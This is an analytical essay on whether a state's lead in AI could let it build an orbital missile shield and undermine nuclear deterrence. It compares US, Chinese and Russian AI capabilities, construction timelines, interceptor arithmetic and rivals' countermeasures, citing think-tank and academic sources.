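The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months.

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run them. According to Epoch AI, the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

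Four months may be an underestimate. The average gap in scores over the same period was 8 points, or about seven months of progress, since the top score has risen by 14 points a year. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar figure, estimating that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own test results implied about two months. The difference came largely from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public set of science questions, the scores were 90% and 96%. According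 to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, both CAISI and Epoch AI test models in simple standard setups rather than in the coding tools that developers train them to use, so the gap in practice could differ.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index came to the opposite conclusion, that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 (Business Today, *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero*, 2026). According to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), that figure comes from Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The top American model had a rating of 1,503 and the top Chinese one 1,464. The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. A 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Arena measures which answers people like, so CAISI's tests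 are a better guide to engineering ability.

Two other results are more relevant to weapons. Epoch AI tests how well models understand furniture assembly from photographs, which is closer to mechanical design than most tests are. The top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In cyberattacks, they trail by six to seven months, according to the same page.

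The cyber gap looks larger in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, never gained full control of the target software in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. China would therefore be at more of a disadvantage if it tried to disable the interceptors by hacking them than if it tried to build better missiles.

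Pimpale also considers China as the builder. The rival would then be the United States, which currently has the better AI.

### What could widen or close the gap

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. An Institute for Progress analysis, summarized by Heffernan, estimated that this should produce a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese companies recover about half of it through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If that estimate is right, stopping distillation completely would roughly double the lead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation, both already under way, could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

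Secrecy could also widen the gap. Pimpale thinks AI companies stay close together because researchers change jobs and take ideas with them. OpenAI's o1 model worked through problems step by step before answering, and Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek had models that did the same within one model generation. A government that treated such methods as military secrets could keep them to itself for longer. But Anthropic has said that its security measures slow its own work, so secrecy could also slow the government's.

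The lagging state can respond by spying. Pimpale considers ideas the easiest thing to steal. Stealing a model's weights would be harder, because the files can run to several terabytes, but it would spare the thief the cost of training. The lagging state could also sabotage the leader's training runs. Pimpale estimates that several kinds of sabotage together might delay the leader by several months, which is about the size of the current lead. But if the leader discovered the sabotage, the spies would lose their access, so he expects intelligence services to steal first and save sabotage for an emergency.

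A chip shortage could also reverse the American lead. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips that American companies use, and Pimpale thinks a Chinese attack on the island would probably leave the United States without new ones for several years. He expects the United States and China to make their own chips by about 2030, after which neither could easily cut off the other's supply.

A lead could grow to several years if AI greatly sped up AI research and only the leader benefited. Pimpale calls this a flywheel, because a country with stronger AI could use it to improve its AI faster. He notes that automated software development is already in wide use and that AI has begun to make new discoveries in mathematics and physics. But he also notes that most assessments find that today's models know a lot and can follow a line of reasoning but don't show much creativity. These observations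 don't measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

The measured trend shows no sign so far that AI is speeding up its own development. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. That is faster than the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models, but the increase came with the first reasoning models. A speedup inside the AI companies could still take months to show in the models they release.

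If progress did double, the effect would depend on which countries sped up. If the United States moved to 28 points a year while China stayed at 14, an 8-point gap would grow to 36 points in two years, or about two and a half years of Chinese progress. If China's progress doubled too, the gap would stay at 8 points, which China would cover in three or four months.

### Why Russia is in a weaker position

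Russia has neither the expertise nor the chip factories to train competitive models. Pimpale expects it to rely on open-weight models several years behind the best, because its military could not safely depend on a service that a foreign company could switch off.

On current evidence, a rival's lag would be shorter than several years. Russia can download Chinese models, as anyone can, and these trail the leading models by four to eight months. But it would need chips to run them at scale, and it cannot make Chinese companies keep publishing them. A company that thought its model was militarily valuable might keep the next one private, and the Chinese government might require it to.

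*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether advanced AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, argues that the United States probably could not disarm China even with a lead in AI, because China could use its own AI industry to strengthen its forces. Russia has a larger and more varied arsenal, but the essay argues that it would eventually fall behind unless China or another country gave it chips and models. In the essay's view, nuclear weapons mainly give a state time, which is useful only if the state can do something with it.

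This argument is convincing over decades but less so over the few years it would take to build a constellation. Russia already fields faster-burning missiles and maneuvering weapons. Its recent trouble has been with flight tests and production, where better AI would help only partly. China also has a reason to help Russia, because an American shield that worked against Russia would be a step toward one that worked against China.

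### From better models to finished weapons

An AI model can change the military balance only once it affects what factories produce. The lead that matters is therefore the builder's lead in finished interceptors over the rival's finished countermeasures, and a lead in AI models is only one part of that.

China's factories may offset its weaker AI. Pimpale thinks the longer advanced AI takes to arrive, the more the contest favors China, because industrial capacity helps a country build chips and power data centers. According to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), China also leads in industrial robots, but AI still does badly at physical work, with robots succeeding at only 12% of real-world tasks. For now, a country with better AI but fewer factories can't simply make up for the shortage with software.

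Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns against this kind of reasoning. She argues that Americans often overstate China's strengths by treating ambitions as achievements and single examples as typical, and that many of these strengths do little for frontier AI. Her objection matters when predicting China's next AI model from robot counts, but less so here, because missile production depends directly on factories. Still, we can't work out from the numbers of robots and silos how many solid-fuel motors China could cast in a year.

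The United States has its own industrial advantage in SpaceX's launch capacity. The first Hami constellation would need about 1,100 Falcon 9 launches. China doesn't need to match that capacity to defend its deterrent, because missiles and ground-launched anti-satellite weapons don't go into orbit. If China wanted to build its own constellation, launch capacity might limit it more than AI.

Computing power could matter even if both states had equally good models. A state with a sixteenth of the chips can run about a sixteenth as many copies of the same model, and automating a large engineering program would take many copies. But that state could give missile work priority over chatbots, and designing a new missile is a much smaller job than designing a constellation and its sensors, command system and production lines. No one has published an estimate of how much computing either job would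 take.

### How long each side would need

Pimpale allows three to five years for building a defense against a weakened second strike, and he puts breakout at two to five years after a state gains a sufficient lead in AI. Two years is shorter than his construction time, so a state could break out that soon only if it had started building interceptors before it had the lead, or if it settled for a smaller fleet. The Trump administration originally estimated that Golden Dome would also take about three years, an estimate that *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous. The present schedule runs to 2035.

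Countermeasures have taken from about two years to more than eight. China destroyed a satellite about two years after its first anti-satellite test, though development had started earlier. Russia's Sarmat had its second successful test more than eight years after its public unveiling. Russia was not racing against an orbital defense, so it might have moved faster under pressure.

Suppose AI makes design ten times faster but doesn't shorten any other step. Without AI, the builder needs three years to design its defense, two to flight-test it, and four to produce and launch it. The rival needs a year to decide to build a faster-burning missile for the 110 silos at Hami, and three years each to design, test and produce it. AI cuts three years of design to less than four months. All these durations are illustrative except the four years for production and launch, which is the middle of Pimpale's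 range.

The table gives the results in years from the start of the builder's program. In the "public" columns, the rival learns of the program at once, as Russia and China did with Golden Dome. In the "secret" columns, it learns only when flight tests begin.

| Who has AI | Builder finishes | Rival finishes (public) | Gap (public) | Rival finishes (secret) | Gap (secret) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
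| Neither | 9.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 |
| Both, equally good | 6.3 | 7.3 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Both, rival seven months behind | 6.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| Builder only | 6.3 | 10.0 | 3.7 | 10.3 | 4.0 |

If both states have equally good AI and the program is public, AI brings both finish dates forward by 2.7 years, and the gap between them stays at one year. If the builder designs its defense in secret, the rival has to start its own design late, but AI lets it finish quickly, so the gap falls from four years to 1.3.

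A seven-month lag in AI adds at most seven months to the gap. The third row is for a rival that waits for a model as good as the builder's before starting its design, but a rival could start sooner with a weaker one. A rival that can't use AI at all would trail by almost four years.

An intact rival force could still retaliate during the year-long gap. In the public case with equal AI, the rival would already have 73 of its 110 new missiles when the builder finished. If the new missiles burned for 100 seconds, a fleet sized for the old ones could stop only about 23 of them at once. The danger would come from a first strike that destroyed most of the silos before their missiles could launch.

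The rival could also start by building more of its existing missiles, which would need no new design. If it ordered 110 more after a year and produced them at the same rate, it would have them by year four, more than two years before the builder finished. The builder would then need twice as many interceptors, which would take more time and money.

The example depends heavily on how long the rival's flight tests take. If they took eight years instead of three, as the Sarmat's history suggests they might, every gap would grow by five years. AI that speeds up only design couldn't shorten the tests.

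### Can the leader answer each countermeasure faster?

Pimpale accepts that the rival will respond, but he argues that the state with better AI can answer each countermeasure faster than the rival can invent the next one, so the rival never catches up.

This is plausible if both the countermeasure and the answer are software. If a rival found a way to jam the satellites' signals, a builder with better AI might write and send out a fix within days. It is much less plausible for hardware. Suppose the builder's AI designs an answer in one month, the rival's takes four, and each state then needs three years to build its design. A full round takes the builder 37 months and the rival 40, so the builder designs four times as fast but finishes the round only about 8% faster.

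The builder may even be slower than the rival to field new hardware. Its satellites last about five years, so if it replaced them only as they wore out, a better interceptor would take two and a half years to reach half the fleet. Replacing them sooner would mean discarding satellites that still worked. Better design alone also can't defeat some countermeasures. Against missiles with shorter burn times, the builder mostly needs more satellites, which it would still have to launch however quickly it designed them.

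The rival will also know about the defense in advance. Pimpale calls this visibility the main strategic uncertainty about missile defense, since orbital interceptors are hard to disguise. He points out that the Soviet Union responded to American missile defense work by expanding its stock of warheads, and that a state with several years' notice could add missiles, decoys and anti-satellite weapons. Neither side had AI then, so we can't tell from the Soviet example how fast a rival would respond to a leader with much better AI.

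The rival also has an easier task, because a builder planning a first strike has to be confident that its whole system will work the first time, while the rival only has to leave enough doubt to deter it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that this doubt would give China time to strengthen its forces, which would create more doubt and more time. A decoy that the builder has never seen, or a few mobile missiles that it can't find, might be enough even if the builder could counter them a year later.

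The best argument for Pimpale's view is that the past may be a poor guide. The same essay attributes the survival of deterrence partly to new weapons always arriving slowly enough for the other side to adjust. If the United States had had modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it might have been tempted to strike first. AI could cause that kind of sudden jump if it sped up testing and production as much as design. The builder in the example would then finish in less than a year, before a rival that took a year to decide had started.

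## Could a one-sided speedup give one state a decisive lead?

A one-sided speedup could give one state a decisive lead, but an orbital shield would not be enough by itself. The builder would also have to destroy most of the rival's nuclear weapons before they launched. If 40 warheads survived and the builder fired three interceptors at each, three or four warheads would still land at the hit rate of today's ground-based interceptors. Much better interceptors could bring that number close to zero. Even then, the builder would be risking its cities on a plan it could never rehearse, and the rival could respond in several ways that need little AI.

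### The main positions

In passages reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that if AI improves very rapidly, a lead of only months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. He expects better sensors and targeting to improve missile defense dramatically.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of advantage that a state might gain from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals without touching their nuclear deterrents, for example by using a cyberweapon to shut down their infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also make those deterrents ineffective. The paper lists a missile shield as one possible route to a monopoly, along with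 sensors that reveal submarines and AI that finds every mobile launcher. It presents these as possibilities, not forecasts.

Pimpale relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which would shift in favor of the state building the defense if AI cut only that state's costs. For that to happen, its rival would have to gain almost nothing from AI for several years. That description fits Russia better than China, whose models trail the leading ones by months.

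*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also expects China to fare better than Russia, and considers the smaller nuclear powers much easier to disarm because they have fewer warheads and some depend on a larger neighbor, as North Korea does on Chinese coal and food. The essay describes a way to win without a strike, in which the leading state uses its economic and conventional strength to extract one small concession after another. That plan is risky because nobody can predict which demand will provoke a nuclear response.

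Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), who work with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* that deterrence will probably survive. To break it, AI would have to help a state destroy a rival's whole arsenal, cut the rival's leaders off from their weapons or block the retaliation. They argue that physics limits all three and that rivals will respond to each. They also point out that the US economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington struggles to make Moscow do what it wants, largely because of Russia's nuclear weapons.

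Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are undecided about whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Nuclear weapons might resist AI because they are old, simple, hidden and not networked, but the systems that transmit launch orders might be open to hacking. They add that even if deterrence held, a state with far better AI could gain a great deal by winning proxy wars, in which nuclear powers generally don't use their nuclear weapons. A country that lost the AI race might then lose its influence abroad but still be safe from invasion.

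Most of this disagreement depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt, which Winter-Levy called the critical question when 80,000 Hours interviewed him and Lalwani for its podcast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that the size of the lead may matter more than who reaches a given level first. A state with AI at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

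### Why the shield need not stop a full attack

The best argument for a decisive lead is that the shield only has to deal with what survives a first strike. The number of warheads that land is:

warheads landing = N × (1 − f) × (1 − p)^n

N is the number of warheads in the rival's arsenal, f is the share that the first strike destroys, p is the chance that one interceptor hits, and n is the number of interceptors fired at each surviving warhead. The share of warheads that survives the strike is multiplied by the share that gets past the interceptors, so the strike and the shield each make up for the other's failures.

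*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads. Suppose a first strike destroys 560 of them, leaving 40. If the shield gets three shots at each remaining warhead, and each shot has a 55% chance of success, about 9% get through, or 3.6 warheads. Without a shield, the strike would have to destroy 99.4% of the arsenal to limit the damage that much, rather than 93%. According to the essay, a first strike combined with a shield could plausibly work, although a first strike alone has little chance of success.

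Pimpale expects AI to help with the strike as well. Radar satellites would find mobile launchers and, in some conditions, could spot the faint wakes of moving submarines. Laser-equipped satellites could detect stationary submarines down to 200 meters in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. Missiles accurate to within meters could use small warheads that cause little fallout. He estimates that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make leaders more willing to order it.

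Winter-Levy doubts that anyone could track every submarine at once. He told 80,000 Hours that underwater drones have low endurance and can't send covert messages far, and that AI would improve their navigation more than their endurance. The rival could also fool listeners by playing recordings of submarines underwater. Russia and China generally keep their submarines close to home, where they can protect them. But from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Winter-Levy stresses that this never came close to allowing a disarming strike, but it shows that a major power can remain vulnerable to tracking for years.

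Missing a single Russian submarine with about 100 warheads would also raise the number landing from 3.6 to almost 13, even if the builder had enough interceptors for three shots at each warhead.

### Forty surviving warheads

The table starts with the case above and changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which changes two. The 55% hit rate comes from ground-based interceptors.

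| Surviving warheads | Hit rate per shot | Shots at each | How misses are related | Expected to land | Chance that none lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55% | 3 | Independent | 3.6 | 2% |
| 10 | 55% | 3 | Independent | 0.9 | 38% |
| 80 | 55% | 1 or 2 | Independent | 26 | Almost zero |
| 40 | 30% | 3 | Independent | 14 | Almost zero |
| 40 | 80% | 3 | Independent | 0.3 | 73% |
| 40 | 55% | 3 | Interceptors can never hit one warhead in ten | 6.1 | Under 1% |
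| 40 | 55% | 3 | A warhead that escapes one shot escapes all three | 18 | Almost zero |
| 40 | 95% | 3 | One chance in ten that the whole shield fails | 4.0 | 90% |

The builder has to buy its interceptors before it knows how many warheads will survive. In the third row, 80 warheads survive, but it has only the 120 interceptors it bought for 40. It can fire two interceptors at each of 40 warheads but only one at each of the rest, so doubling the survivors raises the number that land about sevenfold. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani similarly says that American defenses would probably stop a single missile, but that their hit rate would fall dramatically against a barrage.

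Better accuracy helps the builder just as strongly. Raising the hit rate from 55% to 80% cuts the expected number of warheads that land from 3.6 to 0.3, because each warhead must escape three shots. The builder could get a similar result with interceptors that hit 55% of the time, but only by firing six at each warhead.

Good decoys would undermine that arithmetic, because interceptors would no longer miss independently. In the sixth row the average hit rate is still 55%, but 10% of the warheads cannot be hit. The number landing rises to 6.1, and extra shots could not bring it below four.

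The last row assumes a one-in-ten chance that the whole system fails, for example because of an undiscovered software flaw. Almost nothing lands when the system works, but all 40 land when it fails, so the expected number of landings is slightly higher than in the first row even though the interceptors are nearly perfect. A government could not learn before the war whether its shield would fail, because it can test single interceptors but not the whole shield against a real retaliation.

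The 120 interceptors must also be within range when the warheads fly. If the survivors were 40 single-warhead missiles at Hami, launched together, the defense would need about 30,000 satellites in orbit at the absentee ratio of 248. Three shots at each of 40 missiles would therefore take about as many satellites as one shot at each of all 110.

### How much damage would deter the builder?

Specialists disagree about whether cutting the number of weapons that land from 40 to four would matter. Winter-Levy describes two schools. Most academics hold that once a few weapons can get through, the relative size of the arsenals hardly matters, because the damage is already intolerable. The damage limitation school, which has long shaped US policy, sees an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and holds that a state able to limit its losses can make more credible threats. *Sam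 Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026) summarizes their own view that if 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal survived, it could still do vast damage to the United States.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the decision as a threshold:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

V is the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile, π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival completely, D is the damage if it fails, and I is the cost of the strike itself. If I is small and π is the 2% in the first row of the table, the prize must be worth about 45 times the damage. With interceptors that hit 80% of the time, π is 73%, and the required prize falls more than a hundredfold, to about 0.4 times the damage.

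The formula treats every failure as equally bad, so it overstates the deterrent value of one or two warheads. It also assumes that leaders know π. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Even if he did, he would have to fire hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on that report. The United States had nuclear weapons several years before the Soviet Union did and never used that advantage to disarm it. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to ethical and political limits, which might weaken if Pimpale is right about smaller and more accurate warheads.

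### What a shield would not cover

A perfect missile shield would still leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that steers itself and can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Winter-Levy also mentions underwater drones that submarines could release near ports. Stealth bombers fly far below the altitude where orbital interceptors work. A state could also smuggle small nuclear weapons into the shield builder's territory before a war, much as Ukraine smuggled weapons deep into Russia for its attack on Russian airfields.

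These weapons have drawbacks that missiles don't. Bombers sit at known bases, so a first strike would probably destroy most of them. Smuggled nuclear weapons would sit on foreign soil, outside their owner's secure control, and the discovery of one could start the war they were meant to prevent. Torpedoes are the most serious problem for the builder, even though they can reach only coastal targets. They are slow, but that matters little for retaliation. In the example with 80% interceptors, an average of 0.3 of the 40 surviving warheads would land, so two torpedoes that reached American ports would do more damage than all the missiles.

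Goldstein and Salib describe a more extreme answer that requires no delivery. A weaker state could threaten to detonate a stockpile on its own remote territory, in the hope that the smoke would cause a nuclear winter. Missile defense would be irrelevant, but the winter would harm the state's own people as well as its enemies, and a rival might not believe the threat.

### The rival's political and military answers

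**A larger arsenal.** Pimpale expects a larger arsenal to work in the short term, until the leading state scales up to match. The example above suggests it would work well. If China doubled its arsenal and the strike destroyed the same share, 80 warheads would survive instead of 40, and the builder would need 320 interceptors within reach instead of 120 to keep landings below four. How fast a state can grow its arsenal depends on what it builds. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first new American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The paper warns that a state that builds this slowly might not be able to stay ahead of a rival that used AI to speed up its science. Silos, mobile launchers and decoy launchers take less time, and many ways to hide them, such as netting over roads, don't need advanced AI.

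A state could also put its missiles on higher alert and launch them on warning, before the attacker's warheads land. If China launched half of its 600 warheads in time, the 120 interceptors could target only 120 of those 300. They would miss 54, and the other 180 would face no interceptor, so about 234 would land. This is the quickest and cheapest response, but also the most dangerous. Pimpale notes that submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories could cover 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes, so a government might have only a few minutes to decide whether a warning was real.

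A government that feared losing its leaders might also automate retaliation. Russia reportedly still keeps Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, which passes launch authority downward if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system, according to *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from West Point's Modern War Institute. The institute also asks whether adversaries worried about Golden Dome will come to see automation as necessary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear launches, but there are no agreed definitions or means of enforcement, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the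 Nuclear Balance of Terror*.

**Sabotage of the AI lead.** Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to stop a rival's bid for a monopoly by damaging its AI projects, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The sabotage would begin with spying and tampering with training runs, and could escalate to cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, or missile strikes on data centers. In their view, burying data centers would make construction take three to five times as long and would not stop insiders or hackers. Theft could also narrow the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies generally reached level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

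Pimpale argues that sabotage works only if the rival acts early, because damaging later training runs does little once the leader has trained the AI it needs. Hendrycks and colleagues also rely partly on the threat of missile strikes on data centers, but an orbital shield would weaken that threat, the rival's strongest, as more satellites were launched.

The two states could sign a treaty capping interceptors, satellites or the computing power used for military research. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 so that each would stay vulnerable to the other's missiles. Pimpale doubts that a leading state would sign, because arms control has worked only when both sides gave something up. That objection is strongest when the lead is large and safe. A leader would have more to gain from a treaty if it expected its rival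 to catch up within a year or two, or to launch on warning in the meantime. Limits on interceptors would be easier to check than limits on AI, because other states can count satellites in orbit.

### Acting before the lead arrives

A rival could act before the shield is ready. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* points out that in an ordinary nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives because its ability to retaliate protects it. A state that expects to lose that ability can't count on surviving if it waits. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that foreign governments might accept a risk of nuclear war if they thought a more advanced United States would otherwise threaten their countries' survival.

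Governments have considered preventive attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. One reason to think leaders would hesitate again, according to Winter-Levy, is that they know what nuclear war looks like but not what losing an AI race looks like.

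The Modern War Institute notes that doubt about the nuclear balance might provoke arms racing and more aggressive spying, but might also make a first strike less attractive. It expects decisive leads to be short-lived and hard to recognize at the time. Everyone can see a constellation, but a state that used AI to find submarines and launchers in data it already collected might give no sign of it. A rival could watch the constellation grow without knowing how many of its own weapons would survive a first strike, and so would have reason to assume the worst.

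Worried states are much more likely to take smaller steps than to start a preventive war. Pimpale expects them to build more weapons, shorten their decision times and compete over satellites. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect them to move their launchers faster and let lower-ranking officers decide to fire. Each step protects the deterrent but raises the risk of an accident, whether or not the AI lead materializes. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore advise US officials to be careful about claiming that AI will produce a decisive weapon.

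### Four combinations

The outcome depends on whether both states have comparable AI and whether AI helps defenses and countermeasures equally. The United States and China are now closer to the top row of the table, and the United States and Russia are closer to the bottom row. It is harder to tell which column applies, because cheap launches and accurate interceptors would favor the state building the defense, while decoys and shorter missile burn times would favor its rival.

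| | AI helps both kinds of task equally | AI helps one kind of task more |
|---|---|---|
| **Both states have comparable AI** | No decisive lead. The builder still pays more per missile than the rival. Existing arsenals lose some of their value until their owners add to them. | If AI favors defenses, both deterrents weaken, and whichever state builds first may gain a short lead. If AI favors countermeasures, deterrence becomes more secure. |
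| **One state has much better AI** | A decisive lead is possible over a rival that stays years behind, if a first strike also destroys most of its weapons. A rival only months behind can probably respond before the shield is finished. | If AI favors defenses, a decisive lead is most likely, and so is sabotage or an early attack by the weaker state. If AI favors countermeasures, the weaker state can probably keep its deterrent with simpler technology. |
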